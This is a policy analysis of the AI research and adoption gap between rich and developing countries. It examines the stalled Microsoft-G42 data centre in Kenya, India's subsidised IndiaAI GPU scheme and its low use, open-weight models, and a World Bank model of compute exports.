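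The adoption gap probably has a large effect on income. The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones, and attributes about two-thirds of the difference to wider adoption. This projection assumes that current trends continue.

### Small AI and the ability to check foreign systems

If adoption matters most, poorer countries may not need to build leading models. The World Bank argues that most of them should adopt existing AI and adapt it to local needs. It particularly recommends "small AI", which its *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) defines as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. The model behind such a tool may be small enough to run offline on a phone, or it may be a large one in a distant data centre that people reach by text message or voice call.

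Some of these tools have produced good results. In Ghana, pupils used Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. They gained nearly an extra year of learning, at about five dollars each. In a randomised trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to the PROMPTS chatbot learned more and sought care more often. But careful evaluations are rare. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

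Small AI does not end dependence, because developers usually adapt it from large foreign models. The UN panel is concerned that most countries rely on systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". This reliance can cause practical problems. In Nigeria, an AI tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Another tool, which screens for an eye disease caused by diabetes, rejected over 20% of the images that nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting in its training data. In India, by contrast, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for the same disease, and an existing care network made sure that patients got follow-up treatment.

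Solving these problems took people who could test a foreign system on local patients, find the fault and correct it, and nobody had to train a leading model. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, similarly recommend investing in people's capacity to learn and adapt rather than concentrating only on access. For most countries, then, having too few researchers to evaluate and adapt what others develop is a bigger handicap than having no leading AI developer. The UN panel reports that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

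## What has been tried to narrow the divide, and has it worked?

Governments and companies have tried to narrow the AI research divide by making compute cheaper, teaching AI skills, releasing models openly and building data centres. The International AI Safety Report 2025 expresses doubts about all of these, and later evidence supports some of those doubts. East Africa's best-known data-centre project has stalled, and India has arranged for far more computing power than its companies and researchers use. Open models have probably helped more, although developers who build on them still depend on foreign suppliers.

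### The responses and the doubts about them

Compute is of little use without experts, and the International AI Safety Report 2025 says it is unclear whether providing compute would attract or produce them. This makes it hard to know which to fund first, since good researchers tend to leave countries that have no compute.

Large technology companies also teach AI and digital skills across Africa, Latin America and Asia, and some developers release their models openly. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* reports no evidence that training leads to significant models, and it describes open release as a source of dependence. According to the report, data centre projects like Microsoft's in Kenya are likely to add computing power but do little to narrow the research divide. Many countries also need better electricity and internet networks first, which would cost a country like Nigeria billions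 of dollars. Only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*.

Rich countries' recruitment works against efforts to narrow the divide. A poorer country may pay for someone's training and then lose that person to a richer one, sometimes through a special immigration route for skilled workers.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 concludes that attempts to narrow the divide "have not been successful." The gap remains, but without evidence on the attempts' effects, we can't tell whether they made it narrower than it would otherwise be. The report also judges training by whether it leads to significant models, which is a demanding standard. A course that taught fifty people to test foreign medical software on local patients would fail by that standard.

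The section does not discuss US export controls on chips, which can limit what a government can buy even if it has the money. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, the month the safety report came out, the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped sales to most other countries, including India and Kenya. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

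### The data centre in Kenya

President William Ruto announced the Kenyan project during a state visit to Washington in May 2024. Microsoft and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, planned to invest $1 billion at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, and run the site on geothermal power. Microsoft would use the site to sell cloud services across East Africa. The companies wanted to open it in May 2026 with 100 megawatts of electricity and later expand to 1,000.

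The data centre did not open by that date. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that the developers had not broken ground by September 2025, and that Kenya's Treasury had not approved the funding the technology ministry wanted. Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity, telling local leaders that the data centre would have meant cutting off power to half the country.

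A shortage of power explains why Kenya could not support the full project, but not why nobody started the first phase. Kenya can generate about 3,000 megawatts and uses about 2,400 at peak times, according to Sandy Okoth of the government's investment agency, quoted in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). The full site would have needed a third of that capacity, well beyond the 600 megawatts to spare at the peak. The first phase would have needed only 100 megawatts, about 3% of capacity.

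A dispute over money explains the project's trouble better than a lack of electricity does. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Microsoft and G42 asked the government to pay for a certain amount of computing capacity every year, and that the talks broke down when it would not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted. Okoth similarly said that G42 had sought state guarantees for the whole expansion, which would have made taxpayers liable for a private investment. Ruto also had a reason to stress electricity, since he was using the project to argue for a plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other infrastructure.

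The International AI Safety Report 2025 warns that compute could sit idle for lack of experts. In Kenya, the companies' request suggests that they were not confident of finding enough paying customers, and the two sides could not agree on who would pay for unused capacity.

The Microsoft-G42 data centre project in Kenya is "not formally cancelled", according to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, and Bloomberg's sources thought the companies might scale it back. In August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described it as suspended. Skilled work in Kenya suffered a further setback in October, when Microsoft reportedly told staff that it was closing engineering operations at its Nairobi development centre (Whitehead, 2026, *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering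 Operations*).

Smaller projects have got further. Nxtra, part of the telecoms company Airtel Africa, began building a 44-megawatt data centre at Tatu City in Kenya in September 2025 and planned to finish it in 2026. It could more than double East Africa's capacity, since by one industry estimate all the region's data centres together drew only 30 megawatts in 2025. Microsoft announced $329 million for expansion in South Africa, where it already has data centres. Another large Kenyan scheme, a power plant and AI project in Mombasa worth 90 billion shillings (roughly $700 million), is so far a partnership between two companies, according to Beja's *Mombasa industrial park set for Sh90 billion power plant, AI project*.

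### Shared computing in India

India has gone furthest in offering researchers and small companies cheap compute. In March 2024, its cabinet approved 103.72 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) for the five-year IndiaAI Mission. By March 2026, the mission had "onboarded" 38,231 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI developers use, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The original target was 10,000.

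Private cloud companies own most of these chips, offer them at prices set through a tender, and receive a government subsidy when an approved user rents one. In a reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of India's parliament, the government gave an average tender price of 115 rupees an hour and promised to cover up to 40% of users' costs.

Officials usually advertise a price of 65 rupees, or roughly 70 US cents. The blog veda.ng objects that this matches the tender price of some basic chips, while an H100 costs 153 rupees. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether to count the subsidy. Taking 40% off 153 rupees leaves about 92, the H100 price that the government gave parliament in July 2025, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. The 65 rupees would then be the average subsidised price across all types of chip. Even so, anyone who wants to train a large model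 pays more than the advertised price.

India's subsidised H100 is still very cheap, at about a dollar an hour. The price in Africa was $13.55 in May 2026, against a global average of $7.32, according to figures from the price-tracking company Signwl reported by allAfrica. The Indian and African prices come from different months and different kinds of seller, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

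Yet many of the chips were unused. Of the 33,099 GPUs that providers had committed, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users, who were using 7,418, or 22% of those committed. These figures come from a letter to the providers that The Economic Times reported and veda.ng summarises. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the low use to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

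Lack of money is a plausible reason even at these prices. The Press Information Bureau says the mission chose 12 developers from more than 500 proposals. One of them, Sarvam AI, reportedly got 4,096 H100s for six months. These cost 247 crore rupees, and the subsidy covered 99 crore, so Sarvam had to pay about 148 crore, or roughly $17 million. If the chips achieved 40% of their theoretical speed, they could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, about a quarter of the 10^26 that Anthropic stayed under for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. India's scheme can therefore pay for serious training runs, but only for a few developers at once.

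Users and suppliers interviewed for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) described further obstacles. Leases of at most seven days make it risky to start a long job, and many of the available chips are better suited to running models than to training them. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development organisation at the Indian Institute of Science, said that reliable service was harder to provide than the hardware, and pointed to a shortage of leading AI researchers and of text in Indian languages. Nearly half of the mission's budget goes to compute and about 2% to the programme for shared datasets.

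The International AI Safety Report 2025 was right that compute could go unused, but a shortage of experts is only part of the reason. India has one of the largest AI workforces in the world. Faster approvals and longer leases would probably put some of the idle chips to use without any new researchers.

It is too early to judge the models that will come out of the scheme. So far, IndiaAI has mostly financed projects outside academia. Of the 190 projects it had approved by March 2026, government bodies ran 78, start-ups and small companies 76, and academics and other researchers only 27. Indian developers also still rely on foreign hardware. According to Digital India, a government website, GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country."

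There is even less evidence about training people. The mission's skills programme covers more than 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students, according to veda.ng. These numbers don't show how many will stay in India or go into research, so the evidence gap the safety report identified in January 2025 remains.

### What open models offer

Most Indian start-ups that want compute do not plan to train a large model from scratch. One supplier told Singh that about 60% of demand came from companies running chatbots and similar services, and another quarter from companies fine-tuning models, which means training an existing model a little further on their own data. Kanishk Agrawal, the chief technology officer of an Indian IT company, said building a large language model from scratch is impractical for many start-ups.

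These companies can work as they do because others publish their models. When the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discussed open models in late 2024, the leading examples were American and French. CSIS's *An Open Door* names Meta's Llama and Mistral's models. Since then, DeepSeek and Alibaba have made Chinese open-weight models a strong alternative. Because Chinese models are so close to the best American ones, a developer in Nairobi or Dhaka can download a model far closer to the frontier than any LMIC other than China has produced. Nobody knows how many developers do this, because people can copy a downloaded model and run it without telling its maker.

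Downloading a model also removes some of the risks of renting access to one. The supplier can't switch off a downloaded copy or raise its price, and a hospital can run it locally without sending patients' records abroad. Developers can adapt it to a local language if they have enough text in that language.

Running open models still requires hardware. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, these take up 671 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so R1 needs at least nine H100s. Renting nine at the African price costs about $122 an hour, or $88,000 for a month of continuous use. At the global average price, the same month would cost about $47,000. Much smaller open models run on a single chip or even a laptop, but they are less capable.

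Users of open models also depend on the makers for the next version. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could stop publishing their best models, and a developer who has only a model's parameters cannot rebuild it without the training data and a great deal of compute. Open release has made it much easier to build applications and study existing models. It has done less to narrow the research divide, because it has done less to spread the ability to make new models.

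### Why cheap electricity is not enough

Some countries hope to enter the industry by using cheap electricity to sell computing power abroad. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026), tests this idea with a model of trade among 85 countries.

Each country in the model can produce computing power from chips, electricity and data centres, up to a limit on its capacity. Buyers can purchase it at home or abroad, but foreign computing power has two extra costs. One is delay, since data takes time to travel. The other is what Lokshin calls a sovereignty premium, the extra cost that arises when buyers distrust the country where their data would go. In simplified form,

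delivered cost = production cost × (1 + cost of delay) × (1 + sovereignty premium)

Chips make up about 90% of the production cost, and their price is much the same everywhere, so even free electricity could save only about a tenth. Once Lokshin corrects for energy subsidies, which make some countries look cheaper than they are, production costs differ between countries by only 12% to 20%.

If an hour on a chip costs $2.00 in the buyer's own country and 15% less, or $1.70, in a poorer country with cheap power, a sovereignty premium of 18% cancels the saving. Expensive finance can nearly cancel it too. Lokshin estimates that a local operator who pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a big Western cloud company spends an extra $0.29 an hour, which would raise the $1.70 to $1.99. That $0.29 is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

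With these premiums in the model, distrust among buyers in OECD countries eliminates nearly all the developing countries' potential exports. Actual investment fits this pattern. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer, but it has only 5 megawatts of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most such investment among developing economies, though their costs are mid-range. Lokshin concludes that stable rules, enforceable data protection, dependable power contracts and good relations with buyers' governments matter more than the price of electricity.

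The same reasoning suggests that energy costs explain little of Africa's high chip prices, though they are commonly blamed. Signwl's chief executive cites them along with limited supply. At a fairly high price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws 1,200 watts uses 24 cents of electricity an hour. Doubling that to allow for cooling and other equipment still gives less than 50 cents, while the gap between the African and global prices is over $6 an hour. Scarce supply and expensive finance are more likely causes.

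Lokshin's result is about exports, but a government can have other reasons to build a data centre. If it distrusts foreign suppliers, it might sensibly pay a little more for computing power at home. However, the model gives it no reason to expect foreign customers to cover the cost.

### Adoption or industrial policy?

David Grigorian argues in the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) that poorer countries' governments should avoid costly AI industrial policy, such as paying for data centres that can't easily earn money. Public debt is already high in much of the developing world, and governments often measure the full cost of such policies poorly. Grigorian wants them to focus on adoption instead, by improving governance and creating conditions in which businesses can use AI productively.

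Kenya's talks with Microsoft show how a cost can go unmeasured. A promise to buy computing capacity for years costs nothing when a minister signs it, but becomes expensive if customers do not come. Tax breaks are similar because they reduce revenue without appearing as spending. The World Bank cites a tax holiday for foreign cloud providers that lasts until 2047, and warns of a race to the bottom as countries try to outbid each other.

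Supporters of public investment worry more about who will own the industry. Sahay (2026), in *Developmental AI (with Gilberto Garcia)*, explains that Mexico's government is developing public supercomputers so that the country does not become an "AI maquiladora". Maquiladoras are factories in Mexico, often foreign-owned, that assemble goods for export, and critics say that most of the profit and know-how stays abroad. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, argues that if machines come to do most valuable work, income will go to whoever owns them, so poor countries should help their companies acquire as many as they can. Proenca assumes AI this powerful and does not predict it.

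Other supporters of industrial policy disagree with Grigorian mainly about expensive hardware. Labrunie, Fan and Leal-Ayala (2026), in *AI and the future of industry*, want governments to support adoption, skills, local data and joint innovation, none of which requires a giant data centre. On hardware, the evidence favours Grigorian, at least for small countries with high debts. Kenya, for example, would have taken on a large liability for capacity that its own businesses might not have needed.

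India's approach is less risky because the cloud companies bear much of the cost when chips stand idle. By February 2026 IndiaAI had received only 401 crore rupees, 3.9% of its approved budget. Spending was low partly because few people were using the chips, so it is not purely a sign of good value. But a subsidy that the government pays only when somebody uses a chip is easier to afford than a guarantee, and a smaller country could copy it if enough private providers were willing.

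### The UN and Chinese initiatives

Poorer countries could also share the costs or get help from abroad. The UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance offer them a voice and information, but little money. The resolution that set up the two bodies did not create a fund for chips, courses or power stations. The panel's reports may help governments spend their own money better. The Dialogue lets them discuss shared computing and training, but any programme needs separate funding.

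China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Li offered to share China's experience and products with other countries, particularly in the Global South, but did not commit to pay for a set amount of computing power or training. China's most useful contribution for developers in poorer countries is still the open-weight models that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba began releasing before Li's proposal.
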